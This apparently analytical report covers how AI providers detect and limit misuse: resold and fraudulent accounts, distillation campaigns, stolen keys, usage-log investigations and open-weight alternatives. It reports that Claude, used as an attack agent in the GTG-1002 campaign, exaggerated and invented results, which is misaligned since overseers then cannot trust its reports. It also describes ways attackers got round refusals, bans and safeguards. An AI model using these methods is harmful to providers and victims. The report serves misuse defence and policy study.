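The institute's privacy concerns cover confidential business information as well as passports. To decide whether a company's cybersecurity work is legitimate, a provider may ask what the company is testing and for whom. The answers could reveal the company's unreleased products or its clients' unfixed security weaknesses. Records like these from thousands of customers would give anyone who broke into the provider or worked there a searchable list of targets. Journalists and researchers also often need to ask how an attack works, and the institute fears that some will stop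 asking if they think the government may read their questions, or will move to foreign or downloadable models that no US provider can monitor.

These controls also burden ordinary work, because "cyber-related activity" could mean almost anything from routine software updates to breaking into a network, and a provider that faces penalties for missing a criminal will tend to flag every doubtful case. The Cato Institute points to US banks, which in a single year spent $59 billion on compliance and filed 28 million reports on their customers. The tax authority opened only 275 investigations as a result, or about one for every 100,000 reports. That ratio has the same weakness as a count of bans, because it leaves out the criminals who stayed away from banks. It also counts investigations by only one agency.

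The institute's hardest objection to answer is that people can lie. It imagines a tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang who both ask a model to map the hospital's network. The requests are identical, so the provider asks each of them who they are. The tester tells the truth and the criminal makes something up, so their answers would not reliably show which of them is innocent.

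Yet the same example is a good argument for checking identity, because no filter could tell these two people apart by their requests. How well a check works depends on how much the provider verifies. Anyone can tick a box marked "I am a security professional". A provider that asked for the hospital's written permission, and telephoned the hospital to confirm it, would be much harder to deceive. That would be far too slow and intrusive for a billion people who want help with emails, but it may be reasonable for a few thousand who want working exploits.

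Narrow checks also reduce the privacy problem because they put far fewer passports in a database, and they wrongly reject fewer honest people. Someone whose application fails can still use the ordinary model, whereas Belo's staff lost all access. The Cato Institute itself accepts identity checks when a developer gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems.

The disagreement is largely about what the risky category should include and whether it would grow. The institute expects it to grow, because officials frightened of AI hacking would rather include too much than too little. Helton needed special permission after asking about the settings of a common programming tool, which suggests that a company can make the category too broad without any official telling it to.

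## What audits and company reports show about resold access and fraudulent accounts

When someone buys resold access, the reseller is the account holder whom the provider can check. The user's requests go to the reseller's computers, which forward them to the provider and return the answers. The reseller may know nothing about the user except that the payment went through.

Some resale is open. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers a single connection to many companies' models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, compares OpenRouter to the "transfer stations" that sell users in China access to American models, except that the stations' operators design them to hide where requests come from.

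Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account that turned out to be a relay of this kind. It carried tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. A monitor that treated the account's history as one person's would mix that customer's messages with everyone else's.

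Document checks don't fully solve this. Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of the Chinese market for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that intermediaries forge identity documents and, when that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to complete the check in person. The provider then sees a genuine document and a matching face, but they belong to someone who will never use the account.

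### Anthropic's February 2026 report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using resold access to train their own models on Claude's answers. It attributed over 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

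Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly accessed it through proxy services. Anthropic calls the account networks behind these services "hydra clusters" because the operators replace each banned account with a new one. The networks spread requests over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so no single ban stops them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic didn't say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000.

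Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers. It linked Moonshot's campaign to the company through metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans.

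Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is right, using a proxy service delayed MiniMax's access to the newest model by a day at most.

Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordination across accounts. It also shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, and said fraudulent accounts were most often set up through these routes. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a competing model without making them worse for customers.

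### Larger campaigns by September

These measures did not end the campaigns. In September, Anthropic reported activity by seven Chinese companies, in most cases on a larger scale.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
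| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. According to Uren, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If Anthropic counted the same way in September, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July, or more than two million a day. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic missed much of it in June.

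Alibaba's operators used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved to the second. At the peak, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or around 850 each. If each account cost $50, as the earlier formula assumes, an account that lasted one day at that rate would add about six cents to the cost of each request. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that links a group of accounts may have found a supplier serving several customers rather than a single customer.

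Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly went further, forwarding to Claude requests that customers had sent to the two companies' own models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot over ten days, sent through 5,380 accounts. Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers believing they came from Moonshot's Kimi model. They had never tried to get around Anthropic's rules, and may not have known that their data was going to an American company.

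AI developers can also get conversations to train on without having an account themselves. SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that recorded their users. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company to collect such conversations. Part of its evidence is that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's. Banning a reseller's accounts doesn't stop it from selling conversations it has already saved.

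The September report contains one sign that safeguards made a difference. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because, according to Anthropic, they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a whole network of accounts before acting, instead of banning accounts one by one. It can also require identity documents from accounts that appear to resell Claude or operate from unsupported countries. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

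### What outsiders can check

Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it relied on but did not publish the account records or network data behind its conclusions. No outsider has publicly verified the number of accounts or exchanges, the link to each company, or MiniMax's alleged shell company. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made similar accusations to US lawmakers in February. This gives Anthropic's claims some support, but OpenAI competes with the same companies and has the same interest in restricting them.

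The accused companies have not offered a competing account of what the traffic was, though their silence doesn't confirm the accusations. Fox News asked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for comment in February and had received no reply when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. All three, and Alibaba, later failed to respond to CNBC, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

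The evidence for how much the Chinese models gained is weaker than the evidence that the accounts existed. In February, Anthropic wrote that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. The 150,000 exchanges it had then attributed to DeepSeek seem too few to explain that company's success. By September, Anthropic could cite its own research, in which distillation produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. That research makes it plausible that the campaigns worked, but it doesn't measure what any of the seven companies gained.

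Anthropic also had a political reason to publish. VentureBeat pointed out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prominently advocates restricting chip exports to China, and that the February report used the campaigns to argue for those restrictions. Many readers were unsympathetic because Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

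A lawsuit would have let the accused companies test the evidence, but Anthropic had announced none when Lichtenberg wrote. VentureBeat suggests that suing could be difficult even with strong evidence. It is doubtful whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's answers, and a claim for breach of contract, though simpler, would be hard to enforce against foreign companies that had acted through proxies.

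### The market for discounted access

Evidence of a resale market also comes from outside Anthropic. In 2026, Okta, a company that sells login and sign-up protection, found more than half a dozen services advertising cheap AI access on underground forums and messaging platforms. It thinks these are a small part of the market. Discounts typically ranged from 70% to 90%.

One service said on its website that it could charge 5% to 15% of the official price because it collected accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gave new customers. At those rates, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15. Unless the service had another source of income, it must have paid less than that for each account, far below the $50 assumed earlier. Because the free credit covers the cost of a short-lived account, a ban costs the reseller little.

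A provider often can't stop the resale of its model by itself, because a cloud company may be giving away the credit that pays for the access. A second service, which claimed to rely on start-up credits, showed signs of using Google's cloud. Google offered eligible AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credit. Okta reported the apparent abuse to both Amazon and Google.

Configuration mistakes exposed the customer numbers of both services. The first had 881 users, 872 of them active, and the second had fewer than 1,000. Both are small compared with the network of 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described, although Okta believes the Chinese-language services are much larger. Uren says their customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. Most are presumably breaking the regional rules to do ordinary work, so a reseller's traffic would look mostly harmless even if one of its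 customers were dangerous.

Resellers also lower their prices by splitting one subscription among several people and, in some cases, by selling records of their customers' conversations. A user who goes to a reseller to hide from the provider therefore gives everything they type to a less accountable company.

Okta recommends that providers require a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, which automated sign-up software can't easily mass-produce. Okta had not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But it sells this technology, and fraudsters may not have needed passkeys while so many services accept an email address.

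Uren expects government action against the market to have a limited effect because the market has too much money in it. He thinks penalties for particular Chinese companies are more promising, but doubts that the US government will risk its trade relationship with China. It had recently held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist.

### Whether resellers supply the model they advertise

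A reseller can also cut costs by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check for this by asking the model questions, without help from the reseller or the model's developer.

The method uses questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of an uncommon chemical. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and if a fact is too obscure, a model gives a different answer each time. For some questions between these extremes, one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often give a different one. The researchers collected between 105 and 681 such questions for each model through an official connection.

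They then put the questions to the genuine model again to see how often it contradicted its earlier answers. To allow for chance, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence bound on that rate, p₀. Finally they asked the reseller's model the same questions and counted the disagreements, k, among n usable answers. The test flags the reseller if

P(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

The test flags a reseller when a model with disagreement rate p₀ would produce at least as many disagreements as the reseller's model did less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave conflicting answers to 4.3% of its 681 questions, which puts p₀ at about 6.4%. The test would flag a reseller's version if it disagreed on roughly 8% of the questions or more.

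In trials with 16 models, the test detected all 155 cases in which the researchers replaced a model with another from the same or a cheaper price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models, or in 28 more checks in September 2026. A harder trial, which added unusual instructions to the models, produced two false alarms in 80 checks, both for the same budget model. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, so a customer could afford to repeat it.

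Fang and colleagues then audited real resellers. They tested 28 endpoints, each one model on one platform, across six platforms and found seven inconsistent with the official version, though two of those were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. The clearest case was a supposed Claude Opus 4.6 whose answers differed from the genuine model's 47.9% of the time. In the full audit of eleven platforms, the test flagged 12 of 42 endpoints.

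A flag doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model. The reseller may have added hidden instructions or a search tool, or the developer may have updated the official version since the researchers recorded its answers. The official GLM-5, for example, contradicted itself on 4.2% of questions in March and 16.5% in September. But these explanations don't fit very well with how the flags varied by price. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one, which suggests that at least some resellers were saving money on the cheaper version.

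Passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest either. A reseller that recognised the questions could send only those to the genuine model, or it could divert only some of its customers' requests to a different model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the test reached a 95% detection rate only once the reseller diverted 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. The eleven platforms also aren't a random sample, so the share of flagged endpoints is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

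When a dishonest reseller sells a banned user a weaker model as Claude, the user gets a less useful substitute. This lowers r in the substitution formula and helps the provider limit misuse. But 21 of the 28 endpoints passed, so a banned user who tried several would probably find the real model.

### Stolen keys

A person can also use someone else's account without permission. Programs that use an API identify themselves with a key, which works like a long password, and anyone who copies the key can send requests that the owner pays for. Anthropic says proxy services often use stolen keys and stolen payment cards.

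It also describes attackers it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They took an organisation's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Identity screening could not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer. Anyone checking the usage log would also suspect that customer first. Account-level monitoring is more likely to catch such misuse, since a thief's requests may differ sharply from the owner's, but in this case the difference went unnoticed for a long time.

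Okta suggests replacing permanent keys with short-lived access tokens. That would help if only a token leaked, but a thief who also stole the credentials a program uses to request new tokens could keep getting access until the owner changed them.

In December 2024 Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unidentified people, alleging that they had stolen keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, built software to get round the service's safeguards, and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company described as central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Seizing the website could disrupt the operation immediately, wherever its operators were, but a US judgment would be hard to enforce against a defendant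 in Iran.

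## What usage logs revealed in documented misuse cases

Anthropic could tell from its request logs that attackers had used a stolen key for about three weeks. Usage logs help providers reconstruct misuse afterwards. They can also help prevent harm, depending on how early someone reads them and what they then do.

### From a first signal to a ban

An investigation starts with a signal, such as a classifier's flag, a jump in traffic, a victim's complaint or a tip from another company. Investigators then trace back through the account's earlier requests and answers to find when the misuse began. They can go back only as far as the provider has kept records.

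Next, investigators look for other accounts run by the same people. A shared payment card or private server is fairly strong evidence of a link, but a shared network address may mean very little. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that two related Chinese surveillance operations had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, but unrelated customers of that VPN might use it too.

Linking accounts is usually easier than identifying who runs them. In another Chinese case, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to one operator, but only medium confidence that the operator was a government contractor. Investigators often rely on small inconsistencies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly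 during mainland business hours, so OpenAI concluded they were probably based there.

One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month in 2026 using only stolen keys, according to Anthropic. In such cases, investigators have to separate the thief's requests from the key owners'.

The provider must also decide when to ban the accounts. An early ban limits the harm, but it warns the operators before investigators have found their other accounts. The provider may then notify victims, the police and other companies. Victims often need to know first, since a ban doesn't remove an intruder from their network or change a stolen password.

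Logs can sometimes help a provider find out what a user did with an answer. If the answer is a social media post, investigators can search for its text. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, published by six different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, so the log alone would have been a poor guide to their influence.

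Users' own statements are less reliable. Messages from a romance-scam network in Cambodia suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either claim.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

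Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, two months after the first signal. It didn't say when the campaign had begun, so we don't know how long the group worked unnoticed.

Claude carried out much of the attack step by step, so the logs recorded the attack itself and not just requests for advice. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the most important steps. It based this estimate on the volume and speed of the requests, which peaked at several per second, and on how much more data went into the model than came out as text.

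In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, or about 1% to 14% of the total time. But if the operators spent days building their tools or studying the stolen data without Claude, that time would not appear in the logs, and the human share of the whole operation was larger.

Outside researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous, or as new, as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, a specialist in security breaches, told the technology site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Other critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders check their own systems for the same intruder. The report contains none, and it doesn't give the evidence for the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic's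 September 2026 report did include indicators for several cases.

Anthropic's own findings partly support the sceptics. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Counting every success Claude reported would therefore overstate how often it succeeded.

The bans stopped the group from using the accounts Anthropic had found, and the warnings may have helped some victims shut the group out. Both came too late to prevent the confirmed break-ins. Anthropic also found signs that the operators had passed their access to victims' systems on to other teams, who could have kept using it without Claude.

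### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to the German broadcaster DW.

OpenAI banned the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in the June before the shooting. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided the activity fell short of its threshold for a referral. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reports that OpenAI banned the account without referring her to the police. In a statement quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account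 linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), OpenAI said it had identified the account through both automated tools and human investigations.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the shooting, a police spokesman confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government says OpenAI did not mention the shooter's account at a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack. The company asked for a police contact the day after the meeting, according to Seek Your Sounds.

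Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 during the attacks, whereas OpenAI identified a dangerous person more than seven months before she killed anyone. OpenAI banned her, but the ban did little to restrain her. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted she got around it with a second account.

The decision not to call the police is harder to judge. For a referral, OpenAI required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it argues that reporting people too readily can cause distress, for example when police turn up at their homes. Suppose its reviewers see 10,000 accounts with serious violent content in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If OpenAI refers all 10,000, one report in 1,000 concerns a future attacker. A stricter threshold might cut the referrals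 to 200, including two of the ten. One report in 100 would concern a future attacker, but OpenAI would not report the other eight.

The police may also know things that OpenAI doesn't. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions earlier police contact with the family over mental health and firearms. Messages that seemed ambiguous to OpenAI might have looked much more alarming alongside that history. This is a good argument for a lower threshold for calling the police, at least where they can check such records without sending officers to someone's home. Even so, a call might not have prevented the shooting, since the police might have investigated and found no grounds to act.

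One victim's family alleges in a lawsuit that about 12 OpenAI employees saw a risk of serious harm and wanted to inform the police, but that the company's leadership refused, according to Western Standard's *Law firm provides update on Tumbler Ridge family pursuing civil claims*. No court has tested this allegation. British Columbia also sued in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call" could have prevented the tragedy, as Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports.

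Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI officials to Ottawa in February and demanded new safety measures, Cheng and Jones reported for Reuters. Soon afterwards OpenAI said it had changed its practices and would now have passed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026) adds that the company promised further steps. OpenAI could make that claim whether it had lowered its reporting threshold slightly or a great deal, so the claim does not show how many other people the company would now report. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing the company's procedures.

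Seven months after the shooting, the public still couldn't judge how specific the messages were. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The RCMP has been analysing the shooter's devices and online accounts with help from the FBI, and a coroner's inquest is still to come. A log may therefore help the police reconstruct a crime long before anyone else can use it to judge the provider's decision.

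### A refused request and the campaign that followed

Threat reports seldom describe what users do after a model refuses a request. OpenAI's February 2026 report does so in the case of a single ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused, which would have counted as a success in a tally of blocked requests. But at the end of the month the user asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status report covered five of the plan's six themes.

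OpenAI then checked the user's claims against public evidence. The status report mentioned an unusual hashtag, which investigators found on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October onwards, often alongside matching cartoons. OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced them. The campaign had little reach. Its most-viewed YouTube video had four views, and its most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. The user complained that social media companies had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals may have limited the campaign more than OpenAI's refusal did.

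The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger programme of harassment against critics of the Chinese government. One report claimed that the programme had 300 operators in a single province. Others described experiments with downloadable models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. One prompt described spreading a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, which helped investigators explain events that had puzzled outsiders two years earlier. OpenAI found a Voice of America article from October 2023 about such a rumour, and an X account that had posted an obituary that August.

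Much of the rest remains unconfirmed, and the user had a reason to exaggerate because they were writing status reports. Still, some of the claims were unflattering. The user reported that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them, or about 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo calling the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

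OpenAI banned the account but doesn't say when. The ban is very unlikely to have crippled an operation that had hundreds of staff and could use other models. In terms of the substitution formula, this user had already switched. The investigation was probably more valuable than the ban, because it helped platforms and the people being harassed understand what they were facing.

Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in a case from Mali. A customer there, probably a consultant, had used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the customer, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but the platform kept running on local computers with a local model, outside Anthropic's control.

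### How long to keep the records

OpenAI normally deletes API logs after 30 days, but it keeps a consumer's ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, and then erases them within 30 days. Providers may keep flagged material much longer. The terms Anthropic published in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for two years and their classifier scores for seven.

Logs kept for 30 days would have barely covered the hacktivist's campaign, even if investigators had started on its last day. In the Tumbler Ridge case, logs from June would have been deleted by the end of July, more than six months before the shooting. Keeping logs longer for flagged accounts would have preserved the conversations without keeping everyone else's.

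With zero data retention, a filter could still have blocked the request about Takaichi. But OpenAI would have had no stored conversations to compare with public posts, so it probably couldn't have reconstructed the campaign. The alerts it is testing for zero-retention customers contain no conversation text, so they wouldn't have made that comparison possible.

Encrypted services create a similar gap. The Swiss company Proton encrypts stored conversations with its chatbot, Lumo, using keys that only the user holds. Its computers read each message to answer it but don't keep a readable copy for investigators to search later. Some other services run the model inside sealed hardware that the operator can't inspect. Even a live filter works there only if the operator builds it into the sealed system.

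Police can sometimes recover the conversations from a suspect's phone or computer instead of from the provider. This makes the provider's logs less valuable when police know who the suspect is and can seize the device, as in Tumbler Ridge. Device searches don't help much with an unidentified spy abroad.

A legal dispute in 2025 made the privacy risks of keeping logs clearer. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve its output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this would break its privacy commitments. The order covered consumer accounts and API customers, but not those with zero data retention. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, but it had to keep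 those it had already preserved. In November the court ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Almost none of the people affected had done anything to attract suspicion. A provider that collects records to catch spies may later have to preserve them for a copyright case or give them to a government looking for its critics. Thieves may also steal them. A provider can keep a promise to delete conversations only as far as the law allows, but it cannot hand over conversations it never stored.

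Keeping flagged conversations longer and deleting the rest quickly seems a reasonable compromise for consumer services. If one user in 10,000 is flagged, a service with 1.2 billion users would hold long-term records on 120,000 people. Most of them would be innocent if misuse is as rare as in the earlier examples, so the provider should delete the records of people its reviewers clear. The compromise would lose some evidence, because investigators often can't tell which ordinary-looking requests mattered until a later one looks suspicious.

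### Which cases become public

Threat reports cover only misuse that a provider noticed and chose to disclose. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A company also has some incentive to publish cases where its investigators did well.

Anthropic has studied 832 accounts connected with malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned every one of them, so even this large sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, who may differ a great deal from those it missed.

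Careless users are probably overrepresented in documented cases. The Chinese official uploaded status reports to a service run by an American company. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose members had ChatGPT edit their work reports. Some of the Cambodian scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. Suppose a provider catches 60% of careless operations but only 10% of the others. If 20 out of 100 operations are careless, it will find 12 careless ones and eight careful ones. Readers of its reports might think most operations are careless.

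The Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, became public because the user committed a notorious crime. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable account of the people it flagged for violent content who never hurt anyone. Without knowing how many there were, nobody outside the company can tell how strong a warning the June 2025 flag was.

The published cases make deleting usage logs quickly look safer than it is, because in those cases the provider still had enough records to work out what had happened. If it had already deleted them, it would probably have had no case to publish.

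## Measurements of competing services and downloadable models

The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and the unit behind it was already experimenting with downloadable Chinese models. How much a refusal prevents depends on which other models the user can get and how well they do the job.

### Where a refused user can go

The easiest alternative is a competitor that sells access to a hosted model but blocks less. Zhipu's employees allegedly looked for one when Fable's safeguards got in their way. The user still has an account and a payment record with the competitor, which probably also keeps logs that the police can demand if they have jurisdiction.

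Someone who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such trace with an AI company. They do need suitable hardware and some skill.

A provider hosted in an adversary state may keep logs as detailed as OpenAI's, but foreign investigators can't get them. The host state's authorities, however, may be able to read everything. Such a provider suits a contractor who spies for that state, or a gang that robs only foreigners. It's a poor choice for someone planning an attack that the host state would also want to stop, such as the release of a contagious pathogen.

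Whether a Chinese company's service is adversary-hosted depends on how the Chinese authorities would respond to a foreign request for help. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. (The United States has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either.) It also describes how Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, published a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. These examples concern incidents and software flaws, so they are only weak evidence of what would happen if the FBI asked about a particular customer.

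Some models, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, are available through the developer's own API, through other companies that host them, and as downloadable files. Each host can add filters or leave them out, so a test of the downloaded files doesn't show how the hosted versions behave.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used this index to estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then. They found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better than it, and counted the days since. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three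 months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

"Not significantly better" is a generous test. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On the stricter test, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at release.

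The true gap may be larger still. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Companies also don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that evaluators who want to keep their questions private may run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is, which would overstate the gap.

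For cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. It also ran them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. For both kinds of test, AISI measured the lag by comparing an open-weight model with older closed models that did about as well.

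The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes similar comparisons. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
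| CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

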